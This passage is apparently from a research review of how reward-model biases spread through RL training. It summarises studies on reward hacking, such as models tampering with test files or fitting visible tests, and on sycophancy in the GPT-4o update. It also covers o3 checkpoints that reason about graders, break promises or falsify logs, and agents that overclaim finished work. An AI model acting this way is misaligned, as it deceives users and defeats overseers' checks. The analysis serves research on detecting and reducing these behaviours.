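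Fein and colleagues corrected the preference by finding the average difference between a reward model's internal states for hedged and direct answers, then removing that direction before the model computed its score. This nearly eliminated the loss and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. That such a simple fix worked suggests much of the preference is a response to the wording itself. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also treats confidence as a surface feature that reward models can favor over correctness.

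### Whether training makes the policy more confident

A reward model's preference matters only if training passes it on to the policy. Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, though they report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. On Llama3-8B, PPO lowered calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. On Mistral-7B with direct answers, it raised the error in five of six comparisons, but by less than two points each time.

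Part of the explanation is that PPO also made the models more accurate, which reduces overconfidence even if stated confidence doesn't change. When Llama3-8B reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered its calibration error from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence was the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error, or 98.5% before training and 99.6% afterward.

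Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low stated confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, scores the rest, and adjusts that score r̂ to

r̂ + 2 · ( r̂ − r̄ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

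where r̄ is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above the average. Stating 90% confidence then adds 0.8 points, while stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below the average, the signs are reversed.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama3-8B's calibration error with direct answers was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the first fix and 0.046 with the second. But the second fix left the AUC at about 0.58, so the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence rather than to recognize which answers were wrong.

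Both fixes also depend on the reward model or raters to judge which answers are good, and they may favor a fluent falsehood. The second fix has another weakness when training mixes many kinds of prompt. It compares each score with the average across all prompts, so if stories happen to score higher than factual answers, it will encourage confidence in stories and doubt in factual answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

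### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

A verifier that checks only the name of a city gives "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" the same reward. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better, even if the chance is only 1%. GRPO can make the difference large. In the earlier example of 16 answers with a single winner, a lucky guess gets an advantage of +3.75, while "I don't know" gets −0.25, the same as a wrong answer.

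A penalty for wrong answers changes when guessing is better than refusing. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a refusal scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is higher than the score for refusing only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

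In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how the usual reward affects refusals. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, including 1,032 factual questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located.

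Refusal rates were already modest before training, and they fell in every model. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. On the factual questions, the four trained models refused between 1% and 16% of the time. This training included no factual questions, so a reward on factual prompts cannot explain why the models refused them less often afterward.

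The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point only for refusing to answer them. To make these versions, they had another language model edit the originals, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it ambiguous. The table compares training with and without these problems.

| Model | Factual refusals, ordinary training | Factual refusals, 10% unanswerable problems | School mathematics accuracy, ordinary training | School mathematics accuracy, 10% unanswerable problems |
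|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |

This is good evidence of policy transfer. The two copies of each model differed only in a tenth of their mathematics problems, yet behaved very differently on factual questions. The shared instruction to say "I don't know" probably helped the transfer, because it made the factual prompts resemble the training prompts.

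The experiment doesn't show that the models learned to recognize what they didn't know, because all the factual questions were unanswerable and all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would also score nearly 100% on SelfAware. Testing the same models on easy factual questions would settle this. The training data also taught some unjustified refusals, because only about 87% of the altered problems that Shi, Zhao and Song checked by hand were properly unanswerable.

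### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model guess but rewards it for saying how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

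If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.27 points per answer if it states 90% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts, but its penalties have no upper limit, so a model can do better by failing on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier score avoids this problem.

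The reward still favors guessing, but the reader now sees the model's stated confidence. A guess with a 20% chance of being right, honestly labeled as 20%, scores 0.04 on average. That is slightly more than a refusal, if the refusal is scored as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

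| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA because accuracy improved. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew. In both cases, accuracy and calibration error added up to 100% and the AUC was 0.50, as one would expect from a model that says it is 100% sure of every answer. Before training, the model's average stated confidence was at most about 93%.

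This increase is odd because the ordinary reward never scored the model's statements of confidence. Damani and colleagues asked for them only during testing. One possible reason is that training made the model's most likely words even more likely in general, as Tomihari's analysis predicts, and high confidence was already its usual reply.

Calibration also spread to other tasks, though less completely. The calibration error on the other datasets was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but seven times the error on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the error on other subjects was 0.45 before training, 0.49 with the ordinary reward and 0.25 with the calibration term.

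The reward mattered more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its doubts lowered its error on the other datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the calibration reward reached 0.26 even without such an analysis. All these results concern a number that the model gives on request, so they don't show whether it would also hedge more appropriately in ordinary conversation.

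### From open-ended prompts to factual ones

The experiments with verifiers show that training can change a model's refusals and stated confidence on subjects outside the training. But they all train on tasks with checkable answers. Complaints about chatbots usually concern the opposite direction, where a model rewarded for confident advice or vivid stories then sounds just as confident about facts.

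Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of chatbot prompts, and repeated each condition with four random seeds. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which loses 27 points of accuracy when a correct answer is hedged. The policy's stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, although the reward model's bias against hedging might be expected to make the policy more confident.

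A strong preference in a reward model therefore does not necessarily show up in the policy. The starting model had already been through preference training, so it may have had few hedges left to remove. The KL penalty may also have limited the change.

Confidence did rise when the team discouraged long answers by subtracting up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the AUC of the model's confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, which is evidence against broad damage.

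Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. Under the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for sounding unsure. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but it is a less plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy, since removing a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong. Shorter answers may also have left the model fewer tokens to work out the correct answer.

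Even this experiment doesn't show whether rewarding confidence on open-ended prompts raises it on factual ones, because UltraFeedback contains both. No known study has rewarded confident wording only on open-ended prompts and then measured confidence on factual ones. Transfer is plausible, given how far refusals spread beyond mathematics. But reward models also penalize hedges on factual questions directly, so the shared-reward view can explain overconfident factual answers without any transfer, at least where the training data favor definitive answers.

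The clean test described earlier could fill this gap if it rewarded assertiveness instead of detail in advice and fiction. Researchers would need to count hedges on factual questions separately for right and wrong answers, because a model that hedges less only when it is right has improved.

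## Safety and agentic prompts

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Too much agreement does little harm when the subject is a poem, but it could badly hurt someone who wants to stop taking a medication.

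The case raises the question of whether behaviors that developers reward in ordinary conversation spread to prompts where mistakes do more harm. These include safety prompts, where the model may need to refuse a request or contradict the user, and agentic prompts, where the model acts through tools.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

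Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to it. The flattering answer then scores 0.6 points below an honest one with any one change, but 0.2 points above it with all three. If β = 0.1, the formula for π* divides the odds of flattery by about 400 with one change and multiplies them by about 7 with all three.

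The shared-reward view explains the effect on personal questions without any transfer. People can rate conversations about their own lives as well as casual ones, so users who enjoy being told they are right can reward that answer directly. Users also directly influence safety answers when they mark down refusals, as they do on LMArena. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, and the system prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI also edited the system prompt to reduce the harm before restoring the old model.

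OpenAI's tests had shown little sign of the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. The user trial was not a fully independent check, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used.

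The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A distressed person looking for reassurance is not malicious, so these tests would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI also said it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

### Cheating that spreads between coding tasks

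Experiments on reward hacking give more controlled evidence, because researchers can count how often a model exploits a flawed reward outside its training tasks. In an early experiment from 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice prompts with flawed rewards, including one that favored agreement with the user's stated opinion. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers to each prompt and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. Afterward, the model exploited flawed rewards 2.6 times as often as before on four new datasets, though the increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.

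The same researchers fine-tuned a model on sycophantic answers alone. It became more likely to exploit the reward on most other datasets, but not on the two that least resembled sycophancy, which involved choosing code and acting as an email assistant. In other runs, even training on helpful and honest answers usually increased reward hacking, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) also reported that training on hacks of harmless tasks led to misaligned behavior elsewhere, but most of its training examples were deliberate demonstrations of hacking.

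In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how cheating could arise with less encouragement. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and earned a reward when a test program accepted their solution. They could pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. The researchers could always calculate whether a model had really solved the puzzle, but they did not use this to set the reward.

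Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone. The team then had models imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them with rewards. o4-mini had cheated, unprompted, in about 1.2% of those solutions. Several models that had not cheated before now learned to, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues let the models see up to three tests for each problem and measured the share of passing solutions that involved cheating. On HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, the rate rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 14% and 10%.

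The form of the cheating also changed. On the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had interfered with the test program, but on HumanEval the models mostly wrote code that worked only on the visible examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular trick. When the team penalized cheating on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, which supports the claim that the reward mattered.

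The rates are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they can rise even if the model cheats no more often. Suppose a model solves 96 problems honestly and cheats on four, a rate of 4%. If training makes it worse at programming and it then solves only six honestly, the same four cheats make the rate 40%. The new prompts also looked much like the training prompts and said that only the tests would count. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the habit would spread beyond code.

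### Between conversation and code

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between conversation and code in both directions. They trained a fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B, an older open model, with PPO in one of three settings. The first covered sycophancy, measured by whether the model kept its correct answers when a user disagreed. The second covered length bias, where a model gains reward from needlessly long answers. In the third, the model wrote programs and could see some of the tests, and GPT-4 judged whether it had solved each problem or gamed the tests.

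Their setup encouraged cheating more strongly than ordinary preference training does, because it rewarded the model not only for a high score from the reward model but also for evading an "auditor", a second network that learned to tell exploits from good answers. After training the model in one setting, the team measured its hacking in all three without further training. The table gives the hacking rates as percentages.

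| Behavior measured | Before this training | After training on sycophancy | After training on length bias | After training on code gaming | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Length bias | 8.1 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 31.4 | 78.1 |
| Code gaming | 4.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 61.3 | 59.7 |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training contained no conversations and never rewarded agreement. This increase was 62% as large as the one from training on sycophancy directly. Training on sycophancy also raised code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%, which was 42% of the increase from training on code gaming directly. If these figures hold up, rewarding a model for pleasing people in conversation can make it more likely to cheat on programming tasks.

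The column for training on length bias is the closest to the complaints about elaboration. Training on length raised sycophancy by 5.6 points (15% of the direct effect) and code gaming by 18.4 points (32%). Padding answers therefore seems to have spread less than the other two behaviors, though it still affected other tasks.

Code training raised sycophancy more than length training did, and similarity between the habits in the reward model does not explain why. The reward model's internal states for sycophantic and padded answers were almost indistinguishable, while those for gamed code formed a separate cluster. A detector trained on sycophantic answers also recognized padded ones much better than gamed code, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.58. The policy may represent these behaviors differently from the reward model, or it may have learned a general tendency to seek reward, which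 is the explanation Beigi and colleagues favor.

A general loss of ability could also explain some of the results. A model that has lost knowledge during long training on code may abandon a correct answer more readily when a user objects, and one that has become worse at programming may fall back on fitting the visible tests. Training another copy on the same programming problems, but with hidden tests it could not game, would help separate these effects from a learned habit of cheating.

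It is also unclear which training produced the table. The rates for models tested on the task they trained on, 72.4% for sycophancy and 61.3% for code gaming, are identical to the paper's figures for ordinary PPO without an auditor. The paper also states that training on all three settings led to more hacking than training on any one of them, but in the table this is true only of length bias. The transfer effects are large enough to be worth replicating on a newer model, but one table with these problems does not establish their size.

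### Whether models learn what the grader wants

One explanation for such transfer is that the model learns to work out what its grader will reward. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) presents evidence of this kind of reasoning. It examines part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at a stage when training rewarded capabilities and the model had not yet received any safety training.

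As training went on, the model remarked more often that an alignment test looked like one. The share of answers with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about graders and oversight in general, which the paper calls metagaming, became more common on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain this increase, since in one scenario metagaming rose while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

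More reasoning about graders did not always mean worse behavior. In a scenario where the model could lie to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Later training, between the end of this stage and the released model, reduced metagaming on an impossible coding task only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about graders in that scenario or only stopped writing about them.

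Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested what models do rather than what they write about graders. Using the invented documents mentioned earlier, they taught one copy of each model that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and taught another copy the reverse. They then measured how differently the two copies wrote code. The documents included leadership's opposing preference because a model told only about the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing.

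The team repeated this with three coding-style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They fine-tuned 36 models from each of four checkpoints in the same o3 training run. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences over those of the other authorities more strongly. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed little over training, so the models had not simply become more likely to follow any preference they read about.

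Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, while others learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
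|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so it already behaved as if finishing the task would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar change between checkpoints.

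The evidence is less consistent for agentic prompts in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise scenario, but smaller and mixed on realistic agentic coding exercises. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often in those exercises. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 behaves. The attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, described earlier, did not reproduce the effect.

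Højmark and colleagues used the same method to link reward hacking with attention to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models to cheat on their rewards, and Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader changed these models' use of one common Python construction. After training in reward hacking, the average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Because this choice of style has nothing to do with cheating, the larger effect supports the idea that learning to hack can teach a model something more general than a set of tricks.

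### Why a strategy could travel further than a style

Training on many kinds of task limits a style, such as elaboration, more than it limits a strategy for pleasing graders. Suppose ten kinds of task have equal influence, and elaboration gains one point on six of them and loses one on the other four. A weight that increases elaboration on every task receives a net push of 6 − 4 = 2. If guessing what the grader wants and supplying it gains one point on all ten, a weight that supports this strategy receives a push of 10. No task works against the strategy unless a grader can detect and penalize it.

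A strategy can also produce different behavior on each kind of prompt. A model that has learned to please the grader might agree with the user in conversation and write code that satisfies only the visible tests in programming. Someone who counted just one of these behaviors would miss the connection. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this a "transferable meta-strategy", in which the model treats the evaluator as something separate from the task. The change in how Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated fits this description.

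The strategy depends on the model noticing that a grader exists and guessing what it rewards. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, next to stray data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4. They chose that example by hand, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also found that capability training made a model favor hints about reward over direct instructions. An older seven-billion-parameter model is less likely to reason this way, so the transfer that Beigi and colleagues measured may need a simpler explanation, such as damage or shared internal features.

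Even a capable model might try to please the grader only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on agentic tasks that resemble its training. The o3 run they studied rewarded capabilities, so it is not evidence that learning to please people in conversation teaches a model to please graders elsewhere. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to agentic tasks before and after preference training on conversations alone. If the model had learned to please the grader rather than to follow a fixed style, its behavior would change when its beliefs about the grader changed.

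### Whether agents oversell their work

If a confident style carried over from conversation to agentic tasks, it would probably show up in an agent's final report. Several studies found that these reports can be badly wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent given business tasks almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or incorrect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on the OverclaimBench benchmark and found that they often left work unfinished and commonly gave misleading accounts of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have repaired a database's setup, although its code discarded every database command.

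Such reports matter more than an overconfident answer in a chat because other work may depend on them. A person may accept the result without checking it, and another agent may start from a false account of what already works.

Most of the likely causes these studies propose are in agentic training itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that graders may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. Suppose a grader detects 30% of false claims, gives one point to any claim it accepts, and gives nothing to an agent that admits failure. A false claim then earns 0.7 points on average, which is more than an honest admission would earn even if the grader gave it half a point.

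The same paper also raises the possibility that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. The reward would then never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* points instead to uneven feedback. Faulty code produces an error message, but a poor business decision usually doesn't, so an agent may learn to treat a task as complete once its code runs.

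These studies include no controlled test of any of these explanations. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* explicitly leaves the cause open, though it notes that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. If that attribution is right, training rewarded overclaiming directly on agentic tasks, and the habit did not need to spread from conversation.

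No one appears to have published an experiment that rewards elaboration, confidence or specificity in conversation and then measures the same quality on agentic tasks. The closest result is about honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on trait conversations reduced deceptive tool use. This suggests that rewards in conversation can affect how a model uses tools, but the effects of rewarding a confident tone might not spread as far.

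Existing models might be enough for a first test. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* used a reward model but no agentic prompts, so its developers could compare the model's work reports from before and after that stage. They would need to include both possible and impossible tasks, and to record separately whether the agent finished each task and whether it claimed to have finished. If false claims became more common while the number of finished tasks stayed the same, transfer would be a better explanation than general damage.

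## What the remedies show about the cause

If a remedy removes a suspected cause and the unwanted behavior disappears, that is evidence for the cause. But a remedy can also work without removing the original cause. For example, penalizing long factual answers would shorten them whether the model had learned to write at length from rewards on factual prompts or from rewards on stories.

It therefore matters which prompts a remedy changes. Suppose a model trains on stories and factual questions, and the reward gives a bonus for detail on both. Developers then remove the bonus without adding a penalty. Compared with training under the full bonus, factual answers should change as follows:

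| Where developers remove the bonus | If reward on factual prompts is the cause | If policy transfer from stories is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories only | No change | Plainer |
| Factual prompts only | Plainer | No change |
| Both | Plainer | Plainer |

Most tests of remedies change the reward on every prompt at once, so they cannot separate the two explanations. OpenAI's response to the goblins has a similar problem, because the company both removed the reward and filtered the training data. Calibration rewards are more informative, because they reduced overconfidence on subjects not covered in training, as policy transfer predicts.

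### Editing the reward model

Liu and colleagues designed BiasReducer, published in September 2026, to weaken a reward model's preference for surface features without retraining it. It applies to reward models whose last step is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and answer, w holds a weight for each number, and b is a constant. BiasReducer changes only w.

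It first finds how seven attributes appear in h: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences in h between the preferred and rejected answers in about 54,000 pairs, reserving one feature for each attribute. They used measured differences, such as word counts, to train each feature to track its attribute. For most attributes, they also used rewritten answers, such as longer and shorter versions of the same text, to set which direction of the feature meant more of the attribute.

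The next step finds the direction C in which h tends to move as an attribute increases, and removes some of w along that direction:

w′ = w − λ · ( w · C ) / ( C · C ) · C

With λ = 1, the edited reward has no linear correlation with the attribute's feature. For each attribute, the team chose the value of λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than two points.

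The limit on lost accuracy is needed because the full edit can reduce the weight on correctness. Suppose h contains only two numbers, correctness and length, and w = (1, 0.5). If longer answers in the data tend to be somewhat more correct, C might be (0.5, 1). The full edit then gives w′ = (0.6, −0.3), so the reward model now penalizes length, but its weight on correctness has also fallen from 1 to 0.6.

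BiasReducer chooses edits for each new dataset. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This requires a sample of answers but no labels showing which ones people prefer.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks where style can mislead. Each figure is the average percentage of pairs in which the models scored the better answer higher.

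| Benchmark | Original | Edited | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard (the better answer has the plainer style) | 52.5 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict (people chose the shorter answer) | 32.8 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench (seven kinds of superficial appeal) | 67.0 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

The largest gain only brought the models to chance accuracy. Arena-StyleConflict also contains only pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, so a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right. The gain shows that the models' preference for length weakened, but not that they learned when length is useful.

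RM-Bench-Hard provides more evidence about spread, because it separates prompts by kind and Liu and colleagues chose each reward model's edits once for the whole benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 44.8% on chat, from 32.4% to 43.7% on code, from 40.9% to 48.0% on mathematics and from 84.7% to 89.8% on safety. If a reward model had a separate style preference for each kind of prompt, one set of edits would be unlikely to help with all four. This is good evidence for the part of the shared-reward view that concerns reward models.

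The team then used GRPO to train two policies on prompts from Arena, one with the original reward model and one with the edited version, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Needlessly verbose answers | Sycophantic answers | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 53% | 6% | 274 | 4.24 |
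| Qwen3-4B | Original | 74% | 8% | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 58% | 4% | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 66% | 6% | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 70% | 11% | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 55% | 3% | 291 | 4.01 |

For Qwen, the original reward raised the share of verbose answers by 21 percentage points, and the edited one raised it by five. The differences in sycophancy were smaller, at four and eight answers out of 100. But the training and test prompts came from the same source, and Liu and colleagues did not report the policies' results by kind of prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the reward caused verbosity, but not whether any of it spread from one kind of prompt to another.

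Weakening a style preference everywhere can also lower accuracy where the more stylish answer is better. A fixed length penalty, for example, replaces one preference that ignores the prompt with another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a simple length penalty on RM-Bench. The penalty raised one reward model's accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% where the better answer was plainer, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% where the better answer was more stylish.

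Their own, gentler method finds the neurons (less than 2% of the total) whose activity correlates most with length and four other surface features, and holds those neurons at typical values. This mostly avoided the trade-off but achieved less. When the team trained Gemma-2-9B on labels from one reward model, its answers became 16% longer with the original labels and 14% longer with the corrected ones. Scores on TruthfulQA rose in three of four comparisons, by at most one point. Since the policies' style hardly changed, these results can't show whether rewarding style makes models less truthful.

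### Separate criteria for each prompt

If the problem is applying one standard to every prompt, writing a standard for each prompt should help. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read each prompt before training began and write a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. Another model wrote short programs to check explicit requirements, such as a word limit. During training, a judge model marked each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. The reward averaged the score on these criteria with the share of programs the answer passed and an overall score from the judge.

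The training set contained 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. All four trained models improved at both instruction following and creative writing. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 83.4% to 86.5% on IFEval and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. The two goals need not conflict, even though a reward-model stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* had lowered IFEval scores by more than 20 points.

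Weng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times on the same prompts and changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval (instructions) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Criteria for each prompt | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Criteria and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
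| Criteria, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The ordinary reward model improved writing almost as much as the full method did but slightly lowered the score for following instructions. This fits the shared-reward view.

The written criteria explain only part of the full method's advantage over the reward model. The judge's overall score, which uses no written criteria, accounts for 8.5 of the 13.1 points separating the two on IFEval. Replacing the overall score with criteria made almost no difference on IFEval but added 4.7 points on WritingBench. Much of the benefit for instruction following seems to come from using a judge that takes better account of the prompt, though the judge was also a larger and newer model than the Skywork reward model.

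Weng and colleagues tested their models on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data, but they measured only skill. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores on two mathematics tests and one science test changed by less than a point, and GLM-4.7-Flash improved on all three. The paper does not report whether the answers became longer or more ornate, which a test of whether style spreads would need to measure.

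### When the same standard is wanted

Some researchers train a reward model to treat different kinds of text alike. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses preference labels for one domain, such as English, and only unlabeled text for another, such as Korean. Its method, DIAL, trains a network with two outputs. One learns from the labeled pairs to score answers. The other, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart, while the rest of the network learns to represent them so similarly that the critic fails.

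A bound on the reward model's error motivates the method:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the labeled domain + (K/2) · W

W is the distance between the two domains as the network represents them, and K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar inputs. Making the representations more alike reduces W. But the bound assumes the same true preferences apply in both domains. If people want detail in stories but not in factual answers, DIAL would create the problem the shared-reward view describes.

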